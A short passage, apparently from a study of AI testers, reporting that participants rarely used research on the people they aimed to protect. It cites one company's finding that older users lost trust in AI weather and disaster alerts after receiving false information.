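Few participants used research on the people they were trying to protect, and when asked who those people were, participants gave vague or conflicting answers. One tester's company had surveyed its users and found that older people who received false information from an AI weather or disaster alert were unlikely to trust the technology again. Testers could not have learned this from the alerts themselves, and knowing it might lead them to give false alerts more weight than other factual errors.
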